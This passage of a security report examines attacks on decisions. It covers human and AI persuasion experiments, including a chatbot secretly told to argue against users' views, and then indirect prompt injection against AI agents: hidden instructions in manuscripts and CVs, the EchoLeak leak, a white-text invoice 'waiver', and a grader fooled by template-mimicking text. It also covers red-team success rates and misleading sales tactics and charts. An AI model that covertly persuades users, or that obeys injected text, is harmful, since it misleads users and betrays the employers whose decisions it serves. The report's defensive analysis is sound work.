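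The attacker needed Collin to share control, but the complaints may not have been his main reason for doing so. Jia Tan had also done a lot of good work, and Collin did need help. Nobody has publicly identified the people behind the three names. Investigators suspect that Kumar and Ens were working with Jia Tan, based on the timing of their messages and how little other trace either left online. If so, Collin was wrong to see them as independent users, much as NEI's investors were wrong about the people praising its shares.

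Collin was entitled to give Jia Tan access, so doing so broke no access control. The backdoor clearly violated system integrity, because Jia Tan had permission to change the program but not to let an intruder in through it. A threat model that began with the backdoor would therefore miss the two years the attacker spent gaining the ability to install it.

Some employers have made a similar mistake when hiring. North Korea has reportedly sent thousands of people around the world to get remote IT jobs by deception, and the FBI identified dozens of victim companies from complaints. The wages help pay for the country's weapons programme. Some of these workers also used the network access that came with the job to copy confidential information.

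In employment fraud more generally, the FBI describes online interviews in which the applicant's lips did not match the voice. Complainants reported almost $13 million in losses from employment scams involving AI in 2025. That figure is not limited to North Korean workers, and it is a poor measure of the harm when the applicant's real aim is to get into the network.

### False signals to markets and companies

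On the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside a large building spread on Twitter with the claim that there had been an explosion near the Pentagon. The picture was probably AI-generated. One of the accounts that shared it called itself Bloomberg Feed and had a blue tick, but it had no connection to the news company Bloomberg. A blue tick had previously meant that Twitter had checked who owned an account, but Twitter had recently started selling them.

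The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by about 0.3% and recovered within minutes. The local fire department confirmed that nothing had exploded. The Emulex hoax did far more damage to a single company's shares, partly because investors found a press release about its accounts harder to check than a report of smoke over a famous building.

The timing suggests that some traders or trading programs sold because of the picture, but a 0.3% movement can have other causes. Nobody has established how much the sellers lost, who made the picture, or why. The picture may have been a prank that moved the market by accident.

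The cause of a decision is even harder to identify when a company is responding to public opinion. In August 2025 the US restaurant chain Cracker Barrel introduced a plainer logo, then went back to the old one about a week later after widespread complaints and a fall in its share price. PeakMetrics, a firm that analyses online campaigns, estimated that about 45% of posts on X about the company early in the dispute came from accounts that were probably automated.

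This estimate concerns exposure. Automated posts may have made the opposition look larger than it was, but many real customers also disliked the new logo, and President Trump urged the company to bring back the old one. Managers who saw only the genuine complaints might have made the same choice. Showing that the automated accounts caused a decision loss would require establishing both that they changed the choice and that keeping the new logo would have been better for the company.

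The table compares the main cases. Its last column uses the US legal definition of integrity.

| Case | Decision-maker | Misleading input | Choice | Measured loss | Breach of the triad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, 2024 | An employee | Fake email, meeting and messages | Authorised 15 transfers | $25.6 million | Integrity, through authenticity only |
| Oregon city, 2025 | City staff | False payment instructions | Wired the money | Over $6 million, which the bank recalled | Integrity, and possibly more if there was a break-in |
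| Lynas, 2022 | Residents and officials | Fake residents, alarming claims, selected true statements | None known | None known | Unclear: real accounts, false identities |
| XZ Utils, 2022–2024 | The maintainer | Apparently independent complaints and a false identity | Shared control | No dollar figure | Unclear at first; later integrity, through the backdoor |
| North Korean workers, 2025 | Employers | False job applications | Hired them | No total for these cases | Integrity, through authenticity; later confidentiality in some cases |
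| Pentagon picture, 2023 | Traders | Fake picture and news account | Some probably sold | Brief fall of 0.3%; sellers' losses unknown | Integrity, through authenticity only |
| Cracker Barrel, 2025 | Managers | Automated posts | Restored the old logo | None that anyone has traced to the posts | Unclear |

### What one conversation can do

The fraudsters who targeted Arup had one employee's full attention, while the accounts attacking Lynas had to compete for the public's attention. Experiments with AI chatbots show that this difference can matter a lot.

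*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic.

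The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group, but AI moved opinions 4.6 points further. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters. When 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI, they narrowed the gap but did not close it.

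Much of AI's advantage came from speed. It answered in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Groups of persuaders that made more claims changed opinions more.

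False claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). An attacker may therefore lose little by inventing evidence, at least when the audience can't check it during the conversation.

The fourth experiment measured action by giving each participant a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to the charity Save the Children after talking to either AI or a canvasser. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Most of the people who gave were risking very little, so the result is better evidence about small impulsive choices than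 about large ones.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. A payment fraud may succeed if the victim believes the fraudster for only an hour, so fading would not help the victim, but a campaign against a factory that takes years to build would have to keep renewing its influence.

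### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Participants in those experiments had agreed to a conversation about the issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to wait for an opportunity. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states to use their own chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they divided them at random into three groups:

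- For one group, the chatbot received a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.
- A control group used the ordinary chatbot.
- Another group also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The table gives the results after eight weeks. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and the ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

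| Measure | Covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical amount of text about basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect on the $1,500 proposal could easily have been zero, while the open conversation had a large effect.

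Low exposure explains part of the difference. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered any mention of basic income. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to the chatbot's home page, and the share rose to 60%. In ordinary use, the share would probably have stayed lower.

To estimate the effect on people who actually received the message, Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by the increase in exposure. Being in the covert group raised the chance of having at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, so the calculation is roughly

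0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is twice the average effect, but only about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The covert messages were thus both rare and weak. Receiving more of them did not seem to increase the effect. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but did not change their views more.

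An earlier test in the same study suggests that a slanted chatbot has more influence when the user has a reason to discuss the subject. The researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media, and secretly told it to present a more positive view to some of them. Attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A manager who asks a chatbot to compare two suppliers would be in a similar position, because the manager has brought up the subject the attacker wants to influence.

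Users in the covert persuasion group were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it or to recommend it. However, they did not use it any less during the eight weeks.

### From voters to managers

Neither study tested managers, who differ from these participants in ways that could make an attack easier or harder. Managers often know more about the subject, may have colleagues who check their decisions, and have much more to lose than a £1 bonus. Knowledge may offer some protection, but in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI still beat the human persuaders by 5.4 points among participants who knew more about an issue and by 7.0 points among those who knew less.

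On the other hand, an employee can't ignore the chief financial officer as easily as a voter can ignore a political message, so impersonation solves much of the exposure problem that limited the covert chatbot. It also adds authority, because Arup's employee believed the instructions came from a superior, whereas all the persuaders in these experiments were strangers with no power over the participants. The experiments do not measure how much this authority increases the chance that someone obeys.

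Attackers can also study one manager much more closely than a whole electorate, but it is unclear how much this helps. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results from earlier experiments. In one, messages that AI tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than general ones. In another, tailoring made little difference and the amount of factual information mattered more. A fraudster may gain more from learning who approves payments than from learning about that person's character.

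Beliefs also lead to actions differently in a company. As with the invoice clerk, a change in the manager's opinion matters only if it is enough to cross the threshold for approving a payment, and a second person may still refuse to sign. Political surveys cannot show how close managers are to such thresholds, and the FBI's figures cover only reported crimes, which are usually reported after a payment.

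An average effect can also be misleading about who is at risk. Changing the view of one person in a hundred might decide a close election, but would be of little use to an attacker who must convince a particular finance director. A fraudster who emails thousands of companies, however, does not need to persuade the average employee, because a single payment at the average reported loss of $123,000 could make the whole campaign profitable.

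## Prompt injection against AI agents that make decisions

The persuaders in those experiments had to change a person's mind. When an AI agent makes the decision, an attacker can also try to give it orders through indirect prompt injection, by hiding text in an invoice, a CV or a web page. Most research on this method concerns agents that leak data or take unrequested actions, but it can also change the decisions of agents whose job is to judge.

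### Why a model can mistake data for an instruction

A language model takes in one sequence of text. For an agent that checks invoices, that sequence might contain the company's payment rules, a request to check the day's invoices, and the text of each invoice. The software around the model can label these parts, but nothing forces the model to treat the invoice text only as data rather than as instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) identifies this missing boundary as the root cause of indirect prompt injection, and contrasts it with traditional software, which keeps code and data strictly separate.

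If someone types a command into the address field of an invoice, badly written payment software might run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the software's own commands and the text from the invoice to the database separately, so that the typed command is stored as an address. Nobody has found an equally reliable method for language models. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

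Greshake and colleagues gave an early demonstration of indirect prompt injection in 2023. As *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) recounts, they showed that text from outside sources could change the behavior of applications built on language models, even though those sources had no authority to direct them. The attacker only needs to place text somewhere the agent will look, and does not need to contact the user or have an account on the system.

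Indirect prompt injection differs from a jailbreak, in which the user tries to talk a model into doing something harmful. *PIPETTE* (2026) points out that a model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing the whole request. An agent facing an indirect injection has a harmless request from its user and needs the document to carry it out, so it must ignore the attacker's text and still use the rest. This is particularly difficult for an agent that judges documents, because the person with the most to gain from its verdict usually wrote the document.

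### The confused deputy

Security specialists call a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority a "confused deputy", a term much older than "prompt injection". In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. A customer without access to those records told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted on behalf of two parties and had no way to distinguish whose authority it was using.

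An AI agent with access to a mailbox can be confused in much the same way. An outsider who cannot read the mail can write to the agent, which can. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Thinker to Society*, class indirect prompt injection as a threat to an agent's reasoning, but confused-deputy attacks as a threat that arises once the agent can use tools. The mailbox example involves both, because the agent first misreads the outsider's text as an instruction and then uses its own access to carry it out.

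The comparison with Hardy's compiler is weaker when the agent only gives a verdict. The compiler wrote to a file that the customer had no right to change, so a stricter check on file permissions would have prevented this. An agent that approves a false invoice is making the kind of decision its employer authorized it to make, so file permissions can't separate good approvals from bad ones.

### Leaks, unauthorised actions and wrong verdicts

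A successful injection can make an agent disclose information, take an action outside its task, or reach the wrong verdict while doing its normal job.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, is a well-documented example of a leak. Copilot answers questions using a person's email and files. An outsider could send an email containing instructions for the assistant. When the recipient later asked about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email and send internal data to the outsider's server, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had affected no customers. Such a leak involves a misreading by the assistant, but it is also a loss of confidentiality, so a security team can already classify it using the CIA triad.

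Unauthorised actions are also a familiar result of prompt injection. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes tests by Maloyan and colleagues on widely used coding agents, in which 50% to 80% of attacks succeeded. In one case, text in a project's files made GitHub Copilot run the attacker's commands during routine work. This violates system integrity, and the commands may appear in a log as ones the programmer never requested.

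A wrong verdict is harder to notice or prevent. *AttriGuard* (2026) explains that removing tools that an agent does not need can stop some injections, but that this fails when the attacker's task requires the same tools as the user's. An agent that judges invoices needs to be able to approve them. Even an agent with no tools, which only answers "accept" or "reject", can give the answer an attacker wants.

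### Hidden instructions in research papers

Some of the clearest real-world examples come from academic publishing, where some peer reviewers ask a language model for help. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, identified 18 manuscripts in a public archive that contained hidden instructions for such a model. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), authors often used white or microscopic text to hide the instructions from human readers. Some authors asked only for a positive review, while others supplied a detailed framework for assessing the paper.

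Lin rejects the defence that these authors were setting a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules, because the instructions consistently served the authors' own interests. A trap only has to make an AI-written review recognisable, for instance by requesting an odd phrase, and doesn't have to request praise. Lin allows that motives probably varied, from naive copying to calculated manipulation.

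The count shows that authors tried to influence AI reviewers, but not that any of them got a better review. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the real hidden instructions, which asked for a positive review with no criticism. The model still criticised the paper, and it gave a very high rating both with and without the instruction, so this simple test provided no evidence that the instruction worked.

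Other attempts have been more successful. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* surveys controlled studies in which hidden instructions raised the ratings from several AI review systems and reduced the number of weaknesses those systems reported. The effect on publication also depends on how much a human reviewer or editor relies on the AI's assessment.

Publishers' rules make that reliance hard to see. Lin reports that Elsevier bans the use of AI in peer review, while Springer Nature permits limited use if the reviewer discloses it. A reviewer who breaks a ban has a reason to hide it, so the editor may receive a favourable review under a person's name without knowing that a hidden instruction could have influenced it.

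### Hidden text in CVs

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ for text that a computer can extract but a person cannot see, such as white text on a white page or words in one-point type. Their detector picked out such text by its size and colour, then used a language model to judge whether the applicant meant to manipulate the screening.

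The detector flagged 2,030 CVs, or about 1%. The researchers call this a conservative lower bound because the detector may have missed some. However, in their manual checks, about one flag in seven appeared to be a false alarm, often caused by a decorative element or leftover template text. They also checked 100 CVs that both detection methods had cleared and found no hidden text, but a sample that small is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%. Given the false alarms and possible misses, the true figure could be somewhat below 1% or well above it.

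Applicants also hid text in CVs before AI screening existed. In the dataset that goes back to 2019, 0.6% to 0.8% of CVs contained hidden text until the end of 2023, apparently to fool keyword searches. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that a growing fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they did not test either explanation.

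Over 90% of the flagged CVs contained only hidden skills, experience or other professional details, with no instruction to the model. In the dataset from July 2024 to November 2025, instructions appeared in about 9.5% of the 993 flagged CVs, or roughly 94 of 83,277 CVs overall (one in 900). The study measured how often applicants tried this but did not measure whether it got anyone an interview.

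*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) measured how hidden text in résumés affected candidates' rankings in controlled experiments. Even a small amount of self-promotional text could move a candidate up. DeepSeek-V3.2 responded to both hidden praise and hidden instructions, while GPT-4o-mini mostly resisted praise but was more vulnerable to instructions. The attack worked best when candidates had similar qualifications and few of them used it. As more candidates added hidden text, the advantage shrank quickly and eventually disappeared.

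If only one real CV in 900 contains an instruction, employers still face the conditions in which the method works best. But the employer's loss may be small in the cases where the attack is most effective. If two candidates are almost equally good, choosing the wrong one causes the employer little decision loss, even though the other candidate misses out on a job. The employer loses more when a clearly weaker candidate overtakes a stronger one, which happened less often in the experiments and mainly near the boundary between acceptance and rejection.

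An injected instruction can change a decision without dictating the verdict. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested three kinds of hidden text in an audit of AI hiring systems. The first told the model that the employer had already chosen the candidate and asked for a matching result. The second claimed that someone in authority had waived the requirements. The third asked the model to accept weaker evidence of the required experience but left the conclusion open. The third request resembles lowering the invoice clerk's threshold for payment. The model may assess the candidate's experience correctly and still pass someone it would otherwise have rejected.

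### Grading, content review and purchasing

Developers often use one language model to grade the answers of another, because hiring people to do it is slow and expensive. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested whether an answer could manipulate the grader. They submitted the same text as the answer to every question in AlpacaEval 2.0, a public test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a rival. The text didn't answer any of the questions, but imitated the layout of the grader's instructions. It achieved a win rate of 86.5% after the test's usual adjustment for length, higher than any genuine model's at the time.

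This demonstration used an older grader. Still, a company that chose its AI supplier from such a ranking could buy a useless product even if nobody had altered the questions, the grading software or the published scores.

Agents that review advertisements or social media posts have the same weakness in principle, because the person who writes the material the agent must read wants a particular verdict. A wrong approval can also go unnoticed for longer than a false invoice, because no supplier or bank later asks about missing money. A platform may find out only when users complain about a prohibited advertisement.

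When an agent makes purchases, the attacker is a seller. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) counts programs that extract product details from shop listings among the agents that combine trusted instructions with untrusted web pages. In 2025, Microsoft researchers tested purchasing decisions in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. When a business put strong injected instructions in its messages, customer agents running GPT-4o sent it all their payments, while those running Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the same attacks. Both models are now old and the market was artificial, but the results show that the choice of model can determine whether the attack works.

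### A false approval at the invoice desk

Suppose a company has ordered forty office chairs at $300 each, and the supplier has not delivered them and does not intend to. The company's AI agent may pay only after it has seen a delivery note. The supplier sends an invoice for $12,000 and adds a line in white text claiming that a manager has waived the delivery check for this order. The agent reads the line with the rest of the invoice, treats it as the company's decision, and approves the payment.

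A security team that investigated the next day might make four checks:

- **Access logs.** The agent used its own account to open the invoice, the purchase order and the supplier's record, as it does for every invoice. Nobody else logged in.
- **File hashes.** A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The invoice still has the hash it had on arrival, and so do the company's records and the agent's settings.
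- **Uptime.** The system worked all day, and the agent processed the invoice within its usual time.
- **Payment records.** The money went to the supplier's real account, and the amount was within the agent's limit. The log proves that the agent approved it.

Every check gives a normal result, but the company has lost $12,000. Of the four steps of a decision, the error was in the interpretation, where the agent mistook a supplier's claim for a manager's order. The input arrived intact, and the action followed correctly from the choice. Someone could discover the error by asking the warehouse about the chairs or the manager about the waiver, but neither is a routine check on a computer system.

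Researchers usually describe the damage as a loss of integrity. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* lists integrity as the goal of indirect prompt injection, and *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) specifies that instructions hidden in CVs attack the integrity of the evaluation process. The second description fits the invoice attack better, because that attack breached the system's integrity without altering any files.

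An agent's written reasons might help an auditor detect an attack. If the agent mentions a waiver in its approval note, the auditor can check whether a manager gave one. But if the agent writes only that the invoice met the company's requirements, the note is no use, because the agent writes the same thing about honest invoices.

### Attack success rates in 2026

The best public figures come from contests in which people try to hijack agents. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. An attack succeeded if it took control of the agent without the user noticing, and every model fell to at least one. The research paper on the contest (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American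 government institutes that test AI.

Gray Swan turned attacks from its contests into a benchmark. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published results in its system cards, which describe the tests run on a model before release. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds in a single attempt and within 15 attempts. The figures for the original set come from the system card for Claude Opus 5, and those for the larger set come from the card for Claude Fable 5.1.

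| Set of attacks | Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Original | Muse Spark | Not stated | 16.5% |
| Original | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Larger: 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Larger | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Larger | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not stated | 9.2% |

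On the larger set, most models from other developers had rates between 24% and 53% within 15 attempts. The rate for Opus 5 more than doubled from one set to the other. The attacks had changed, and some requests in the later tests went to an older model, so the figures reflect the particular test more than a fixed property of the model.

Repeated attempts help the attacker less than they would if each had an independent chance of success. At 3.1% per attempt, 15 independent attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed at least once 38% of the time, but the measured figure was 20%. This suggests that some scenarios were much easier to attack than others, and a criminal who found an easy one could reuse it. Anthropic makes a similar point about email, where the same hidden text can reach a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that follows it. A false invoice that works against one agent might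 work at every office running the same agent, whereas human clerks would each read it a little differently.

Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can practise. Gray Swan's tool Shade uses earlier attempts to learn which attacks work. Anthropic gave the newest version of Shade 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios that it had trained on. Shade succeeded in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 91% against Opus 5. Against Fable 5.1, it succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios.

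Another safety system sends requests that look like hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in that test came from the older model's replies. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A company that buys an agent for its newest model may therefore depend on a weaker one for part of the work. Turning on Anthropic's probes, which check incoming material for signs of an injected instruction, cut the success rate from 57% to 13%.

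Anthropic considers this test much easier for the attacker than a real attack, because an outsider usually doesn't know how the target's system is set up and risks detection with every attempt. That is reasonable for a single company's private system, but if many companies use the same invoice agent, an attacker could buy a copy and practise on it, as Libicki's attacker could with the bank's loan program.

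TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attacks typed directly into a chat with GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time. Hidden attacks succeeded less often against the other two versions of the model, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%). Gray Swan's original benchmark ranked the three in the opposite order, with attack success rates within 15 attempts of 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

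For some models, there have been few published injection tests to compare. When VentureBeat reviewed the safety documents of four developers in May 2026, Anthropic had published injection tests for four kinds of agent, OpenAI for one, and Google for none. Meta had a benchmark of 97 agent tasks.

Newer models have continued to improve on most measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports gains for the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 too. This matters because companies that screen thousands of CVs or invoices have a strong reason to use a cheap model.

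### Whether the benchmarks would notice a wrong verdict

Most of these tests count only leaks and harmful actions. Gray Swan's benchmark covers attempts to send out private data, destroy data, compromise a system or cause an unintended payment. A false approval that led directly to a payment could count as an unintended payment, but an undeserved "accept" for a research paper or a candidate would not fit any of these categories.

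Some safeguards are also less useful for protecting decisions. In tests of agents that use a web browser, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios when Anthropic turned on its strongest protection. Without it, 3.7% of attempts succeeded. That protection combines the probes with a second program that blocks potentially dangerous actions. The second program would do little to protect an invoice desk, because approving an invoice does not look dangerous. Only the probes might catch the supplier's white text.

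Researchers could extend the tests to verdicts, but they would have to change how they count successes. *PIPETTE* sets out the usual method. It uses τ′ for the complete record of what the agent does during an attack, and asks two questions with yes-or-no answers:

Φ_adv(τ′) = 1 if the agent completed the attacker's task, and 0 if it did not

Φ_user(τ′) = 1 if the agent completed the user's task, and 0 if it did not

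An attack counts as successful if Φ_adv is 1. This criterion works well for data leaks, because an agent almost never sends a passport number to a stranger unless someone has told it to. But an agent that processes invoices routinely approves them, so if the attacker's task is to get an invoice approved, Φ_adv can be 1 even when the hidden text had no effect. Φ_user can also be 1 after a successful attack, if the user's task was only to process the invoice and the test does not check the agent's decision.

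The hidden instruction in *Publish to Perish* is a real example of the first problem. It requested a positive review and the model wrote one, so a simple count would record a success. The researchers avoided this mistake because they also ran the model without the instruction. For false invoices, the same comparison is

effect = P(approve, with hidden text) − P(approve, without hidden text)

where P is the share of invoices that the agent approves. Suppose the agent wrongly approves 2% of false invoices by itself and 5% when they contain hidden text. The effect is three percentage points. If each invoice is for $12,000, the attack raises the average decision loss by $360 per invoice.

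The choice of test cases matters just as much. The agent already approves 97% of genuine invoices, so if the researchers added the same hidden text to those, counting approvals would give a success rate of at least 97%, even though the company had lost nothing. To measure harm, they need cases where the attacker wants a wrong decision, and they need someone who knows the correct decision. The correct decision is easy to determine for an invoice with no matching delivery, but much harder for a research paper, because expert reviewers often disagree about whether a paper should be published.

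Tests of systems that rank candidates also need to vary the number of attackers, because one candidate's gain depends on what the others do. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* recommends testing hiring systems with several attackers at once. A test with only one attacker would overstate the advantage each gets when half the applicants hide instructions in their CVs. If every applicant in the test did so, their advantages might cancel out and make a vulnerable system look safe.

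## Misleading an AI agent without giving it instructions

Suppose the supplier who never delivered the forty office chairs leaves out the white text and attaches a forged delivery note. The company's AI agent follows its rule of paying only after it has seen a delivery note, and pays $12,000. In attacks like this, the agent obeys only its owner, but the attacker supplies evidence, framing or social signals that lead it to the wrong choice.

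The boundary between this kind of attack and prompt injection is slightly blurred, because a statement worded as a fact can change the rule that the agent applies. "A manager has waived the delivery check" can do this because it concerns the company's own instructions, whereas "The chairs arrived on Tuesday" only affects what the agent concludes about the chairs.

### Why a perfect filter would not help

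A filter that perfectly removed instructions from incoming material would delete "approve this invoice" but leave the forged delivery note, which contains no instruction. The company can't remove all of the supplier's factual statements either, because the agent needs them to do its job. Removing only the false ones would require knowing whether the chairs had arrived, which is what the agent is trying to find out. Even then, true statements that mislead would still get through.

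Misleading an AI agent without giving it instructions is the attack on agents that most resembles deceiving a person. A forged delivery note could fool a clerk and an agent in the same way, whereas a clerk who found "approve this invoice" hidden in white text would not feel obliged to obey it.

### False claims by sellers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) also tested false claims that contained no instructions, in the simulated market where injected instructions had directed all of GPT-4o's payments to the attacker. Some businesses claimed awards they had not won, others invented 50,000 satisfied customers, and others warned of food poisoning at nearby competitors. These claims had little effect on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid more to businesses with fake credentials or fake popularity.

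But every model strongly preferred the first offer it received. Agents accepted that offer 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. A business with a poor offer could exploit this by replying fastest. That probably wouldn't be a decision attack, because replying quickly doesn't mislead anyone.

How often an agent chooses a product is also a poor measure of how much a seller's claim can cost the buyer. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the cost in money. They showed agents two headphones or coffee makers with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to the description of one of them. They then raised that product's price until agents chose it only half the time. If S(g) is the share of trials in which agents choose the product at a price premium of g, the sentence is worth

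PE = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½

where PE stands for "price-equivalent". The full audit covered seven models and 113,472 trials. At equal prices, six of the conditions looked about equally strong, because agents chose the promoted product at least 95% of the time in each. But their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. For a $100 pair of headphones, the weakest of these would offset a price increase of $1.60 and the strongest an increase of $21.40.

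At equal prices, choosing either product causes no decision loss, since they are otherwise identical. An agent that buys the promoted $100 headphones at a 20% premium wastes $20 if the added claim is false or irrelevant. If the claim is true, paying more might be reasonable, because popularity can be a sign of quality. One comparison avoids this difficulty by describing one product with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which mean the same thing. The first wording still earned one of the largest premiums, with no benefit to the customer.

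### How a marketplace steers agents

A marketplace can influence an agent by deciding what the agent sees first, without making any claim about a product. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a test in which shopping agents chose products from the top half of the page 77% of the time. In the same test, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that agents were much more likely to choose a product with an "Overall Pick" tag and less likely to choose one with a "Sponsored" tag.

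In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) measured how often such methods steer agents away from the best purchase. They built nine simulated marketplaces and wrote 52 shopping requests, each with exactly one best product. Every marketplace had two versions with the same products and prices, one neutral and one that used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, scarcity claims and costs that appear only late in the purchase. Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% of the time in the other.

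Of the eight techniques, sponsored placement did the most damage by itself. In one test, the researchers moved an inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, agents opened the product's page in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterwards, they opened the page in all 60 runs and bought the product in 48. Greater visibility alone cannot explain the increase in purchases, because agents had opened the page in most runs even when the product was lower down.

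Agents also stopped searching too early. In a marketplace with 2,112 products, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best one in 90% of runs when the layout was neutral. With the sales techniques turned on, it failed in all 50 runs, each time stopping at the first of 88 pages of results.

The researchers distinguish this from an attack, because a marketplace may be working as intended while serving a different goal from the customer's. Intent to mislead is the most likely of the four conditions for a decision attack to be missing. A marketplace operator who sells the top slot to the highest bidder may not care what buyers conclude from a product's position. A seller who buys the slot because agents mistake prominence for quality comes much closer to an attack.

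### Misleading charts and planted facts

A chart can mislead even if every figure in it is correct. If the vertical axis starts at 90 instead of zero, a small difference looks large. In *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 13 agents 140 tasks that required a decision based on a chart, such as which region to prioritize. Each task had a version with a clear chart and one with a misleading chart, and neither contained a planted instruction. The misleading charts reduced the average success rate by more than 34 percentage points.

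GPT-5.4 completed 112 of the 140 tasks when the charts were clear. With misleading charts, it failed 62 of those 112, and in 56 of the 62 failures it took the wrong action that the chart suggested. Someone who chose the chart could therefore often have predicted the agent's mistake.

An attacker can also plant false facts where an agent will search. Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier work in which specially written web pages made commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit competing products. Such pages may include instructions as well as false evidence, so this result does not show how well planted facts work alone.

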